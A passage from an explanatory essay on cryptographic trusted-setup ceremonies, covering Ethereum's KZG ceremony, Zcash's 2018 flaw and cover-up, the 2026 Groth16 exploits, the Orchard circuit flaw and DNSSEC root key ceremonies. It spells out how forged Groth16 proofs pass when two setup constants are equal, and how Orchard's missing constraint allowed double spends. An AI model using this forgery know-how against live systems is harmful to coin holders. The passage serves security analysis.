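When a contributor's turn came, the sequencer sent the current strings to their browser, which multiplied each element by the right power of the secret and returned the result. The sequencer checked that the new points were valid and that no secret was zero, then passed the strings to the next person. It rejected incorrect results, so the Foundation could encourage people to write their own software without worrying that a bug would spoil the ceremony. Contributors could later look up their entry in the transcript, which served as a receipt. Contributors with an Ethereum address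 could also claim a commemorative digital token.

Ethereum did not end its ceremony with a random beacon. The *KZG10 Ceremony audit report*, by the security firm SECBIT Labs, attributes this to later research that removed the need for one. As Wang and colleagues summarise the reasoning, the last contributor can bias the string slightly, but not enough to break the proofs.

Earlier projects called the sequencer a coordinator. Beekhuizen preferred "sequencer" because it did not exaggerate the server's power, which was only to decide who went next. But an operator with that power can also keep someone waiting forever. The random draw made this harder to detect, since a person who never got a turn could not tell exclusion from bad luck. Wang and colleagues list five properties of an ideal ceremony: it should give people enough time to contribute, work without a central coordinator, admit anyone,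 keep its records available and document everything. They found no ceremony with all five, most commonly because of reliance on a coordinator.

### Counting contributions and counting people

The ceremony opened at 13:13 UTC on Friday 13 January 2023 and ran for 208 days. The Ethereum Foundation reports 141,416 contributions, 132,021 (93.36 percent) from people who signed in with an Ethereum address and the rest from people who signed in with a GitHub account. In a talk the previous October, *The KZG Ceremony*, Beekhuizen (2022) had promised ten times as many participants as earlier setups. The next largest ceremony in Wang and colleagues' table had 5,347 contributions, about a twenty-sixth of Ethereum's total.

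To discourage people from contributing repeatedly, the organisers accepted only Ethereum addresses that had sent a certain number of transactions before the ceremony began. They changed that number several times.

| Dates in 2023 | Earlier transactions required |
|---|---|
| 13 January to 13 March | 3 |
| 13 March to 1 April | No new logins, though people already in the lobby could finish |
| 1 to 16 April | Closed except for special contributions |
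| 16 to 25 April | 128 |
| 25 April to 8 May | 64 |
| 8 to 25 May | 32 |
| 25 May to 27 June | 16 |
| 27 June to the close on 8 August | 8 |

The transactions had to predate the ceremony, so nobody could create a qualifying address after hearing about it, but many people already had several. The draft text for the website told contributors that signing in would "ensure you are a unique human". After the ceremony, the Foundation called the same requirements "minor impediments" and acknowledged that many contributions clearly came from linked addresses controlled by one person or group.

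The Ethereum Foundation also warned other projects not to use the list of contributors to decide who should receive an airdrop. In an airdrop, a cryptocurrency project gives away coins, often to people who took part in something earlier. Hoping for an airdrop is an obvious motive for contributing from many addresses, although nobody has shown how many of the repeat contributors had that motive. The number of people who took part is unknown. Contributors had claimed over 76,000 commemorative tokens when the Foundation published its record, but one person could claim a token for each address.

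The Foundation replies that the repeated contributions did no harm, because each still mixed in another secret. This is true, since a person's later secrets cannot cancel anyone else's. But they also add little security, since anyone who compromised that person's computer probably obtained all of them. The number of independent safeguards is therefore much smaller than the total of 141,416 contributions.

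### What the crowd added to security

The main danger in a ceremony this large is a flaw that many contributors share. Adding more people who use the same web page does not reduce that danger, so the exact number of contributors matters less than it might seem.

The organisers published a specification that outsiders could build from and offered up to $10,000 for a fully featured program, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *KZG Summoning Ceremony Timeline*. Wang and colleagues call the outcome a model for other ceremonies and say it had ten implementations. The Foundation's own list also has ten entries, but two are versions of the same browser interface. The nine distinct programs use five cryptographic libraries, and four of the nine rely on the same one. That is still far better than in 2016, when every compute node started from the same disc. A saboteur who wanted every secret in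 Ethereum's ceremony would have had to corrupt all the programs that anyone used.

Contributors may not have spread evenly across those programs. Van Epps described the average contributor as someone who opens the browser, adds their randomness and gets on with their day. For these people, the Foundation supplied both the page that generated the secret and the server that collected the result. The alternative programs protected everyone, because one sound contribution is enough, but probably only a small minority of careful people used them.

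Two firms audited parts of the system. SECBIT checked whether the cryptographic code matched the specification. Sigma Prime checked the sequencer for crashes, queueing mistakes and accidental censorship, and also examined the browser interface. The version the public used differed from the one Sigma Prime had examined, though the Foundation said the differences were minor.

For two weeks in April, the Foundation closed the public queue and gave longer slots to people with more elaborate plans. It documented 14 special contributions, among them these:

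- A company called Cryptosat contributed from its satellite, Crypto 2.
- A team detonated four pounds of explosive, recorded the tremor with a seismograph and destroyed the storage media with a rifle.
- Forty people in New York spent a day making an album while four offline laptops listened through their microphones.
- A camera tracked a dog called Charlie as he ate biscuits scattered on the floor.
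- A board-game player built a tower that rolled dice, photographed them in a sealed chamber and turned the results into 1,024 bits of randomness over the course of a game.

The secret is a number of about 255 bits, which an ordinary computer can generate instantly. The dice and the dog guarded against a defect in the ordinary generator. The Foundation's other reasons are that offline machines later destroyed by their owners would have been hard to steal from, and that the people involved had reputations to lose and published detailed accounts, so a dishonest organiser would have struggled to fake or recruit all of them. The special contributions therefore address the concern that most of the 141,416 contributions might have come from one organisation, which the total alone cannot rule out.

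The Foundation's claim that the special contributions used different software is weaker. According to its records, 12 of the 14 used the same program, written in Go, and the same cryptographic library. If that program had mishandled its inputs, the secrets would have been equally bad whether the randomness came from the satellite or the explosion. One of the other two contributions used a program written entirely in JavaScript, and the other used an iPhone app whose author had also written the cryptographic library.

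### Summoning

The Foundation called the event a "coordinated public ritual". Its announcement opens with a legend in which travellers through dark forests must summon a being called DankShard, named after the planned upgrade. Every inhabitant of the "Lands of Ether" adds something to light the way. The website had a "Summoning Guide" and called its users Summoners. As part of the joke, the ceremony opened at 13:13 on a Friday the 13th.

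The ceremony's announcement said that participation mattered "beyond the technical output", because ordinary users rarely get to contribute directly to Ethereum's core protocol. Van Epps said that ceremonies are generally about "coming to consensus on a process", by which he meant that a community has to agree that the string is legitimate as well as compute it. He added that participants could confirm that the final result included their contribution, and would know that they themselves had been honest and had discarded their secret.

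This last benefit does grow with the number of contributors. The ten-thousandth contributor hardly changes the chance that someone has stolen τ, but gains as good a personal reason to believe in the result as the first. For a contributor who used the hosted page, that reason depends on the page being trustworthy, since almost nobody would have noticed if it had sent their secret elsewhere. A programmer who wrote their own client has a much stronger reason, though both had the same experience of taking part and could claim the same token.

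The ritual language could encourage people to confuse belonging with security. In the legend, everyone's small light is needed, but the protocol needs only one good contribution and gains almost nothing from most of the others. The organisers did explain the one-honest-participant assumption, and what could break the setup, in plain terms later on the same page. The ritual language also served to invite the public to take part, whereas Wilcox's wizard hat in 2016 decorated a process that outsiders could not join.

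Van Epps had wanted a ceremony for the Ethereum community, and the login rules largely confined it to that community and to programmers. An address with 128 earlier transactions indicates an active user, and even the original minimum of three excluded anyone who had just heard of Ethereum, unless they had an established GitHub account.

### Who can check the result

The transcript is a 242-megabyte file that anyone can download. It contains the final strings and a short entry for each contribution. Each entry includes the running value of τG, a public value derived from the contributor's secret, and any signature. The transcript doesn't include every intermediate version of the strings, which would have taken up roughly a terabyte because each contributor handled about 7 megabytes by Wang and colleagues' count.

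The transcript and the verification software are enough to check the ceremony's outcome. The software runs the pairing checks on the final strings and on all 141,416 entries, and compares the file's hash with the one the Ethereum Foundation published. Users can run these checks on the ceremony's website, which means trusting more of the Foundation's code, or with a separate program. Two of the independently written clients can also verify the transcript.

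Larger setups can take much longer to check. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) cites the designers of the 2017 protocol, who found that checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a program with about two million multiplication steps. At that rate, checking 87 updates one after another would take about 80 hours. The designers did not see slow checking as a problem, because they expected the coordinator and any interested volunteers to do it.

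Baghery argues that this is unsafe, and that either every end user or every participant should verify the final string. If nobody does, a coordinator could discard all the contributions and publish a string made from a number it chose. The string would not match the published record, but someone would have to run the checks to find out.

To make wider checking feasible, Baghery combines many of the equations into a few, so that a verifier can test them together. If the combined test fails, a recursive version helps locate the bad contribution. Baghery describes the saving as substantial, enough to make verification practical for large ceremonies.

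The demand that everyone verify seems too strong, though. The checks are deterministic, so one competent person who runs them and reports a failure can protect everyone else, as long as the others hear about it and are using a file with the same hash. Most Ethereum users rely on such people. This is a second one-honest-participant assumption, about checkers instead of contributors. It is easier to satisfy because a newcomer can still run the checks years after the ceremony has closed to contributions.

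Faster algorithms also don't help most people check the setup for themselves. Someone who presses the "verify" button and sees a green tick has learned only that a program reported the file as valid. Van Epps admitted that few people were really "digging into our setup", and the community he was describing has an unusual number of programmers.

### Setups that never close

A setup can instead be updatable, meaning that anyone can multiply in another secret at any time, and one honest update protects the string from then on. Ethereum's string has this property, and Beekhuizen called it almost trivially updatable. But the developers had to build one fixed string into Ethereum's software, because a commitment made with one τ can't be checked with a string made from another. New contributions would be useless until everyone switched to the updated string.

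Wang and colleagues list 80 contributions to *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, each taking about a day and involving 97 gigabytes of data. At least 15 of the later ceremonies in their table started from the string as it stood after contribution 54, so they gained nothing from the contributions that followed. An open setup keeps improving, but its users benefit only if they keep moving to the latest version.

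In principle, a verifier who trusts nobody could update the string personally before relying on it. Baghery, Mertens and Sedaghat (2023) measured the computation needed to verify and update strings for several proof systems that allow this. This approach could suit two companies dealing with each other, but on a public blockchain every prover would need a separate string for each verifier who did this.

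Other researchers have tried to remove the coordinator. In Nikolaenko and colleagues' design, a program on Ethereum checks each contribution, but Ng and colleagues cite a cost of $315 for one contribution to a string of only 1,024 elements. At that price, the KZG ceremony's 141,416 contributors, who paid nothing, would have paid about $45 million in total.

Ng and colleagues cut the cost in two ways. First, their program accepts a new string without checking its whole pattern. Anyone who spots a bad element can submit a short proof of the error, and the program then reverts to the last valid string. This makes strings of up to 32,768 elements affordable, about 16 times longer than before. Second, an operator can collect many contributions and submit them as one update, so the contributors share the fee.

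The operator could then try to drop Alice's contribution while making her believe it was kept. It has to publish a list of public keys that add up to a certain total. If it controls a key B, it could list Alice's key A next to a fake key B − A, so that the two add up to B. Alice would see her key on the list and assume her contribution was included. Ng and colleagues prevent this by requiring a signature from every key on the list. The operator can't sign for B − A because nobody knows the matching private key. This design removes the need to trust the operator, but contributors still have to check the list, and someone still has to look for bad elements.

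In *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation*, Hassan and Rouhani (2026) propose replacing the string regularly. Small groups of the servers that run a rollup would take turns generating a new one from scratch. In simulations on a single machine, with some servers disconnecting or submitting invalid data, groups of six took 47 to 99 seconds on average and groups of twelve took 113 to 275, depending on the length of the string. The paper is inconsistent about a crucial step, because in one passage each server deletes its secret immediately, while in another the servers reveal the committed values at the end. If those values are the secrets, anyone could multiply them together to obtain τ.

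If the servers do delete them, a stolen secret would compromise only one period's string. Hassan and Rouhani acknowledge that a new string does not repair an old one. Starting from scratch also discards the protection that earlier contributors provided. If each of six servers independently fails half the time, any one string has a 1.6 percent chance of being compromised, but over a hundred strings the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 79 percent. If a single forged proof can steal money from an application, one compromised string may be enough for a theft. Adding each group's secrets to the existing string would avoid this, because the hundredth string would then have the protection of all the groups before it.

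## Flaws that ceremonies missed and a step that was skipped

Adding contributors to a trusted setup makes it less likely that anyone still holds the secret, but forgery is sometimes possible without it. In 2018, a cryptographer at the Zcash company realised that the published transcript of the 2016 ceremony contained the information needed for counterfeiting, even if all six participants had done everything right.

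### A transcript that counterfeiters could use

Ariel Gabizon found the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to speak about the ceremony's protocol at a conference in Curaçao. Electric Coin Company (2019) traces it to a paper by Chiesa, Tromer and others that described Zcash's original proof system. The paper's procedure for generating parameters produced extra points that honest provers never use. The ceremony followed this procedure, so its participants computed the extra points too. Zcash's users never received them, because the file format for the parameters left them out. But the company had published the ceremony's full transcript so that outsiders could check it, and the transcript included them.

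A simplified version of the check shows why those points were dangerous. To check a payment, Zcash's software turned the payment's public part, a number x, into a point xP, where P was a published point. It added this to a point R from the prover, and the main test used only the total, xP + R. A forger who had a valid proof for x could therefore try to make it pass for a different number y by replacing R with R + (x − y)P, which left the total unchanged.

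To prevent this, the software also required the prover to supply sR, where s was one of the secrets the participants had destroyed. An honest prover could compute sR without knowing s, because the parameters included s times each point that provers could legitimately use. P was not supposed to be one of those points, but the extra points in the transcript included sP, which a forger could use to compute s times the altered R.

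The participants computed exactly what the protocol specified, so neither watching them in any of the six rooms nor checking the transcript against the protocol would have revealed the flaw. An outsider could have noticed that the transcript contained points the software never used, but recognising the danger took rare expertise. Bryan Parno, a researcher at Microsoft, had analysed the paper in 2015 and found a different mistake. The proof system had no security proof of its own and relied mainly on the proof for a similar, older system. Zcash's cryptographers later tried to write a proof and still missed the flaw.

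### The cover story

Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe, who confirmed the flaw, and they told Zooko Wilcox and his brother Nathan. The four kept it from everyone else for eight months, including the company's engineers. Nathan Wilcox deleted the transcript from public view, and the company claimed that someone had deleted it by accident. Bowe had an encrypted backup on a USB stick. He kept the key while Zooko Wilcox put the stick in a safe deposit box, and they later decided to destroy the backup.

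Gabizon proposed an emergency upgrade with new parameters. Bowe suggested hiding the repair inside Sapling, an upgrade that would use a different proof system and parameters from a new ceremony. They chose Bowe's plan. Most contributors to the new ceremony therefore did not know they were helping to replace a broken setup.

The company had published the transcript so that people could check the 2016 ceremony for themselves. From March to November 2018, outsiders without a copy could not do so, and the company gave a false explanation for the transcript's absence. Publishing a version without the extra points would have been risky, because it would have shown experts which points mattered. Any such transcript contains values computed from the secrets, so it is safe to publish only if no combination of those values helps a forger. Nobody had proved this for Zcash's transcript, and some of its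 values could in fact have helped a forger.

Electric Coin Company also reassured users that few people had downloaded the transcript. That made an attack less likely, but it also means that few outsiders can have checked the ceremony during the year or more that the transcript was available.

Sapling went live on 28 October 2018 and fixed the flaw. Three weeks later, Bowe rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs and posted it. The organisers had valued the discs as evidence of a possible break-in, but they ended up preserving the transcript after the company had destroyed its own copies. Outsiders could compare the rebuilt version with the hashes that the team had posted in 2016.

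In November, the company told two other affected projects, Horizen and Komodo, that they had a serious flaw, but not what it was. It disclosed the flaw publicly on 5 February 2019. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reported that a smaller currency called Bitcoin Private was apparently still vulnerable that day. Bowe told him that the team had seen no way to warn Bitcoin Private's developers responsibly, partly because of reports that someone involved had secretly created coins.

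Silence until October seems defensible, because a leak could have let somebody create unlimited coins unnoticed. The false explanation does longer-lasting harm, because the next time an operator reports that part of a ceremony's record was lost by accident, outsiders will have to consider whether the operator is hiding something.

### Two equal constants

Sapling's proof system, Groth16, has several independent security proofs, but they assume the setup is complete. In early 2026, two projects lost control of their money because nobody had completed their setups.

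Veil Cash ran privacy pools on Base, a network connected to Ethereum. In the pool that failed, users deposited 0.1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) at a time and later withdrew it by proving they had made a deposit, without revealing which one. FoomCash ran a lottery on Base and Ethereum that also used Groth16 proofs for withdrawals. Both teams used snarkjs, a popular tool for creating Groth16 parameters.

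Groth16 needs the second, program-specific phase of contributions as well as a powers-of-tau string. When snarkjs starts this phase, it sets two public constants, γ and δ, to the same well-known point as a placeholder. Each contributor then runs a command that multiplies δ by a secret random number. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, a post by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such software, explains that neither project had any second-phase contributions. With no participants in that phase, the assumption that at least one was honest could not hold.

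A Groth16 proof consists of three points, A, B and C. The verifier computes a point X from the public statement and tests whether

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(X, γ) · e(C, δ)

where e is a pairing and α, β, γ and δ are public constants from the setup. If γ and δ are equal, the last two terms combine into e(X + C, γ). A forger can choose C = −X, which makes X + C zero and the combined term 1. The test is now whether e(A, B) equals e(α, β), so the forger copies α and β from the public parameters and uses them as A and B. The proof passes for any statement at all. zkSecurity demonstrated this with a program for proving that someone knows two factors of a number. Its forged proof for 999 passed, although the forger had not supplied any factors.

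A small example modulo 11 shows how the forgery works. Suppose α is 2, β is 3, X is 4, and γ and δ are both 1. Pairings multiply the hidden numbers, and multiplying pairings adds the results, so the forger needs 2 × 3 to equal 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 + C × 1. C = 7 works, because 4 + 7 is 0 modulo 11. If one contributor had multiplied δ by 5, the forger would have needed 4 + 5C to be 0, which requires C = 8. Finding that value means dividing by 5, a number only the contributor knows. A single contribution would therefore have prevented everyone except the contributor from carrying out this attack.

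In this case, a witness could have seen the problem, because the two constants were public and anyone who knew that they should differ could have compared them. But nobody had taken responsibility for checking before the money moved. Rekt's *Default Settings*, an article on a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts, notes that when Pashov Audit Group audited Veil Cash, the contract containing the constants was outside the agreed scope. zkSecurity admitted that the same thing could have happened to one of its own clients, because auditors often don't see what a team finally deploys, and said it would insist on reviewing deployment in future. Another firm, Dedaub, then showed that the check could be run at scale by scanning many Ethereum-compatible networks for the same mistake. It found no other affected contract with significant recent activity or money.

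Published accounts of the losses differ. Around 20 February, an attacker emptied a 2.9 ETH pool at Veil Cash by withdrawing 0.1 ETH 29 times in a single transaction. According to Rekt, a monitoring group rescued another 2.025 ETH from Veil's other pools, the attacker returned the 2.9 ETH, and Veil said it had recovered everything. zkSecurity's summary mentions a loss of 5 ETH, which is probably the sum of the two amounts.

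FoomCash lost control of far more a few days later. zkSecurity gives figures of $1.4 million and $1.5 million in the same post, while Rekt gives $2.26 million. The money was in tokens, so the figures may differ because of how each was converted into dollars. zkSecurity says that white-hat hackers, who break into systems to protect them, took nearly all the tokens before a thief could. One of them worked for zkSecurity and was claiming a bounty that FoomCash had advertised. Rekt counts the whole sum as a loss and mentions a dispute over the bounty. It also says that the project's account of an "elite white-hat response" doesn't match the blockchain record. Neither says how much FoomCash got back, so its net loss is unclear.

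### A flaw without a ceremony

Zcash launched Orchard, a pool of private coins, on 31 May 2022, using a proof system that needs no trusted setup. Four years later, a flaw was discovered that could have let anyone who knew about it counterfeit coins there too.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that some private numbers satisfy a set of equations, called a circuit. If an equation is missing, the circuit is under-constrained, and a cheat can use a false number that the equation would have ruled out. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes what was missing from Orchard.

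When someone spends an Orchard coin, their software publishes a nullifier, a serial number computed from the coin and one of the owner's keys. Zcash rejects any nullifier that has appeared before, which stops people from spending a coin twice. An owner who could use a different key each time would get a fresh nullifier for the same coin, so the circuit checks that the key fits the coin's address. It multiplies a base point by a number derived from the key and requires the result to match the address.

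For example, again modulo 11, suppose the base point is 2G, the correct number is 4 and the address is 8G. A wrong number, 6, gives 12G, which is 1G, and should fail. But the circuit only required the prover to use the same base point throughout the main part of the multiplication, without requiring that it be the coin's actual base point. A cheat could enter 5G instead of 2G, and the check would pass because 6 × 5 is 8 modulo 11. Each wrong key gave a new nullifier, so the owner could spend the coin repeatedly. The same gap let an attacker who had learned the private details of someone else's coin steal it by authorising a payment with their own key.

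Anyone could have read the code, but watching the system run would not have revealed the flaw, because an honest user's software always entered the correct point and every ordinary payment and test worked. The flaw went undetected for four years despite multiple audits (BlockSec, 2026).

Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found it on 29 May 2026. Shielded Labs, which supports Zcash's development, had hired him in April to look for such flaws. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, say that he used Anthropic's model Opus 4.8, released the day before, for a targeted review of the circuit. With the model's help, he also wrote a working attack that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

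The developers first blocked all Orchard payments, late on 1 June, Denver time. Josh Swihart, whose company led the repair, said this step reduced the risk without revealing the full problem, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. About a day later, a second upgrade reopened the pool with a corrected circuit. The developers disclosed the flaw publicly on 4 June, six days after Hornby found it, compared with eleven months for the 2018 flaw.

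Nobody could show that the flaw had never been exploited, because the proofs hide everything that would distinguish a second spend from an honest one. Wilcox and colleagues thought an attack unlikely, since leading cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and Hornby had better tools than most attackers, but they advised users not to rely on this assessment. In 2019, Electric Coin Company had made a similar argument about rare expertise. The argument is reasonable for most of Orchard's four years, but weaker for the last few months, when other people also had capable AI models.

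The price of Zcash's currency, ZEC, fell by more than half after the disclosure, then rebounded by 42 percent. It was about $475 in late July, $1,255 on 6 November and $747 on 26 November, and the wider cryptocurrency market fell sharply before the last of these dates. These swings are too large and have too many other causes to measure how many people believed the supply was sound.

### Counting coins at the boundary

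Zcash has a safeguard called turnstile accounting, which does not depend on the proofs being sound. Amounts inside a private pool are secret, but amounts entering or leaving it are public. Zcash's software adds up the deposits, subtracts the withdrawals and rejects any block that would take the total below zero. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) compares turnstiles to "blast doors" because they stop counterfeits in one pool from inflating the supply outside it. Zcash has enforced the rule since May 2019. The rule partly delivers the public coin count that Wilcox had proposed after the 2016 ceremony.

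In the following example, honest users deposit 100 coins and a forger creates 40 more inside the pool.

| Event | Public total | Genuine coins not yet withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users deposit 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The forger creates 40 | 100 | 100 |
| The forger withdraws 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Honest users withdraw 60 | 0 | 40 |
| An honest user tries to withdraw 1 more | Rejected | 40 |

A ceremony can prevent only forgeries that need the secret. The turnstile limits the damage from any counterfeiting, whether the cause is a surviving secret, a mistake in a paper or a missing equation. Checking it takes only addition and subtraction, and the checker doesn't need to trust the people who ran the setup.

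But the turnstile detects forgery only when someone tries to withdraw more than the pool should contain. In the example, the forger has already withdrawn 40 coins by then, and the honest users who were slowest to withdraw bear the loss. If the owners of those last 40 coins have lost their keys, nobody ever tries to withdraw them and the forgery is never detected. The turnstile also can't detect theft, since a stolen coin leaves the pool like any other. And it works only when there is a public total to check, which there isn't if a forged proof concerns someone's age or whether a program ran correctly.

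This explains why people could disagree about Orchard without contradicting the facts. OSV says that the turnstile confirmed Zcash's total supply was intact, which is true of the coins outside the pool. In *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, Schneier (2026) complained that no one could know whether the flaw had been used to steal money, which is true of what happened inside the pool. The pool held about 4.5 million ZEC, roughly 27 percent of the supply, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Zcash (ZEC) Ecosystem Approves Ironwood Upgrade Consensus Rules* (2026).

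The counting software can also fail. From August 2024 to April 2026, zcashd, one of the two programs that ran the network, had a bug that could switch the turnstile off when the same block was announced more than once, which happens routinely. Jayu and colleagues pointed out that the bug could not create coins without a separate counterfeiting flaw. Orchard had one at the time, and Hornby found it about six weeks later. The other program, Zebra, would still have rejected an excess withdrawal, and the network would have split publicly.

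### Emptying the old pools

Wilcox and colleagues proposed a new pool to settle the doubts about Orchard, and it opened as Ironwood on 28 July 2026. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reported that about 40,000 ZEC had moved there that day, while 3.6 million remained in Orchard. By 26 November, Ironwood held about 85 percent of all ZEC in private pools, according to CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026).

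Orchard now allows only withdrawals, so new deposits can no longer cover a shortfall. If the pool empties almost completely and no withdrawal is blocked, any counterfeits that got out can only have replaced coins that their owners never withdrew. This is weaker than the proof of "the non-existence of counterfeit Zcash" that Wilcox and colleagues hoped for. One user on the Zcash forum also objected that a quick forger could move fake coins to the new pool before honest users moved their real ones. The turnstile ensures that no more coins leave Orchard than entered it, but it can't stop this because it can't distinguish fake coins from real ones.

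To prevent another missing equation, Ironwood's developers used formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the circuit meets its specification. Bowe said the work had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs" from Ironwood. An earlier audit is a reason for caution. zkSecurity (2026) spent a week in June examining the repaired Orchard circuit, which Ironwood reuses with minor changes, and found no flaw that affected it. The auditors also proved the circuit sound, but they had translated it by hand, with help from AI, and no software checked that the translation matched the real code.

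One component gave wrong results for empty messages, but the AI-written translation allowed only non-empty ones, so the proof went through despite the flaw. The flaw was harmless in Orchard, which never uses empty messages. zkSecurity was already working on a proof with a mechanical link to the code. Bowe's claim is only as strong as that link was when Ironwood launched.

Sprout, the pool that depended on the 2016 ceremony, has closed. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reports that an upgrade on 5 November made the pool's last 12,224 or so ZEC, worth about $15 million at the next day's price, unspendable. The pool still had a positive balance at the end, which fits Electric Coin Company's belief that nobody used the 2018 flaw. But a forger could have withdrawn coins unnoticed if enough genuine owners had left theirs in the pool, and owners can no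 longer test the balance by trying to withdraw them.

Sapling still holds about 400,000 ZEC and still depends on parameters from a ceremony. In The Block's *The time to prepare for a cryptographic breakthrough is before it happens* (2026), a developer team called Zakura urges users to move their coins out of Sapling. It cites a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) and unconfirmed rumours that AI laboratories had made progress on factoring large numbers. Zakura calls a practical break of Sapling's pairings "highly speculative". Such a break would let an attacker forge proofs even if all the contributors had destroyed their secrets. The turnstile would limit the forger's withdrawals to the coins left in the pool, and the people who had not moved those coins would bear the loss.

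## The DNSSEC root key ceremonies

Zcash's developers could open a new pool of coins and urge everyone to leave the old ones, but the internet's domain-name system has only one root in general use. The people who manage the root's key therefore have to keep it secret and working, and occasionally replace it while the system stays in use.

The domain-name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. A resolver, usually run by an internet provider or a company, looks up names for its users. It starts with the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for .com, .jp and every other ending, and queries those servers about the rest of the name. DNS originally gave resolvers no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker could send people to a fake site by supplying a false address. An extension called DNSSEC lets resolvers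 check that answers are genuine. The operator of each zone signs its data, and the zone above publishes a record that authenticates the operator's key. For example, the root zone contains a record for .com's key, and the .com zone contains one for example.com's key.

The root zone has no parent zone that could authenticate its key. As CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2025) explains, each resolver therefore needs a trust anchor, a setting that specifies in advance which root key to accept.

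The root has two kinds of key. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone, holds the zone signing key (ZSK), signs the zone with it and replaces it every 90 days. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates the DNS, holds the key signing key (KSK) and uses it to sign the ZSK. A resolver uses the KSK to check the ZSK, then uses the ZSK to check the entry for .com. Because ICANN makes so few signatures with the KSK, it can keep the key locked away for almost the whole year.

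### One key, held in one country

The DNS root zone has been signed since 2010. ICANN keeps the key signing key (KSK) at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. ICANN and Verisign are both American, and ICANN managed the root under a contract with the US Department of Commerce until 2016. Other governments had reason to ask what would happen if an American court or agency demanded a signature.

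DNSSEC also made it harder to ignore the official root. Without signatures, a network operator who objected to a change could give its users an edited copy of the list, and their software would accept it. A resolver that checks signatures rejects the edited copy unless the operator also installs a different trust anchor.

A foreign government might fear that someone in the United States would secretly use the KSK to forge answers, or that the United States would openly order a change to the root, such as removing a hostile country's domain ending. Ceremonies can help only with the secret forgery. To remove an ending, Verisign would delete its entry and sign the shorter list with the ZSK it already holds. Resolvers would accept the result because every signature would be genuine.

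ICANN relies partly on outside volunteers, called Trusted Community Representatives, to guard against secret use of the KSK. ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026) describes them as independent security experts from around the world. It adds that other critical organisations hold comparable events in secret, and that witnessing and recording every step reinforces confidence that "no single person or organization has unilateral control". This fairly describes control of the KSK but not of the root zone's contents, which Verisign can sign without any volunteers present.

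### Who has to be in the room

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, usually holds four ceremonies a year. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, last revised in 2018, sets out the minimum attendance. A ceremony administrator performs most of the steps in the script, while an internal witness checks that the administrator follows it and writes down any deviation. A second administrator and a second witness stay in the ceremony room when the first pair goes into the safe room, so that no one is ever alone in either room.

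Two more people, the safe controllers, open the two safes. One safe contains the HSMs and their supporting equipment, and the other contains the credentials that activate the HSMs. If each controller can open only one safe, neither can assemble a working system alone.

Each HSM has seven smartcards, and any three can activate it. Volunteers called cryptographic officers are responsible for the cards, and each site has its own set of officers. Between ceremonies, the cards stay in locked boxes in the safe, and the officers take the keys to the boxes home. IANA tries to bring at least four officers to each ceremony in case one can't perform the role.

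A separate group of volunteers, the recovery key share holders, would be needed only if ICANN lost the working copies of the key and had to restore it from a backup. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) distinguishes their role from that of the officers. Their shares also need maintenance. In April 2024, IANA replaced two of these holders and reissued the cards, according to its public calendar, *Root KSK Ceremonies*.

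The remaining required roles are a member of the team that manages the KSK, a system administrator, an outside auditor and a representative of Verisign. If one person fills each of these roles, the minimum attendance is thirteen, of whom eight work for ICANN. The other five are the three officers, the auditor and Verisign's representative. Members of the public and journalists may attend as external witnesses, but a ceremony can go ahead without them.

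### Ceremony 62

On 31 March 2026, Aaron Foley, IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced on a public mailing list that the sixty-second ceremony would take place in El Segundo on 12 August, with the following day as a backup (Foley, 2026). This gave anyone who wanted to watch more than four months' notice, whereas Zcash's organisers had told the public nothing until their ceremony was over.

Verisign starts preparing one or two months ahead by creating the key signing request, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). This file lists the public keys that the root will use in the next quarter, and IANA stores it securely until the ceremony. The quarter is divided into nine slots of ten days, each with its own set of keys to sign. The second slot begins on the eleventh day, which fits ICANN's practice of changing the KSK on the 11th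 of the month.

The request for Ceremony 62 covered the last quarter of 2026, when ICANN planned to replace the KSK itself. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists the files it published afterward, and the timestamps in their filenames give a rough timeline of the afternoon.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:00 | Scheduled start, 1 p.m. in El Segundo |
| 21:12 | Audit log of the HSM called 7W |
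| 22:01 | Signing log for the change to the new KSK ("forward", phase D to E) |
| 22:07 | Signing log for a return to the old KSK ("back-out", phase E to D) |
| 22:12 | Signing log for staying with the old KSK ("extend", phase D to D) |
| 22:17 | Signing log for a further retreat ("back-out", phase C to C) |

At Ceremony 62, the HSM's log began more than an hour after the scheduled start, and the first signing log began two hours after the scheduled start. Before signing, participants carry out the checks against the previous ceremony's record that APNIC described. They also had to destroy two HSMs at Ceremony 62, which may have added to the wait. At the next ceremony they only had to sign keys, and the first signing log began 85 minutes after the scheduled start.

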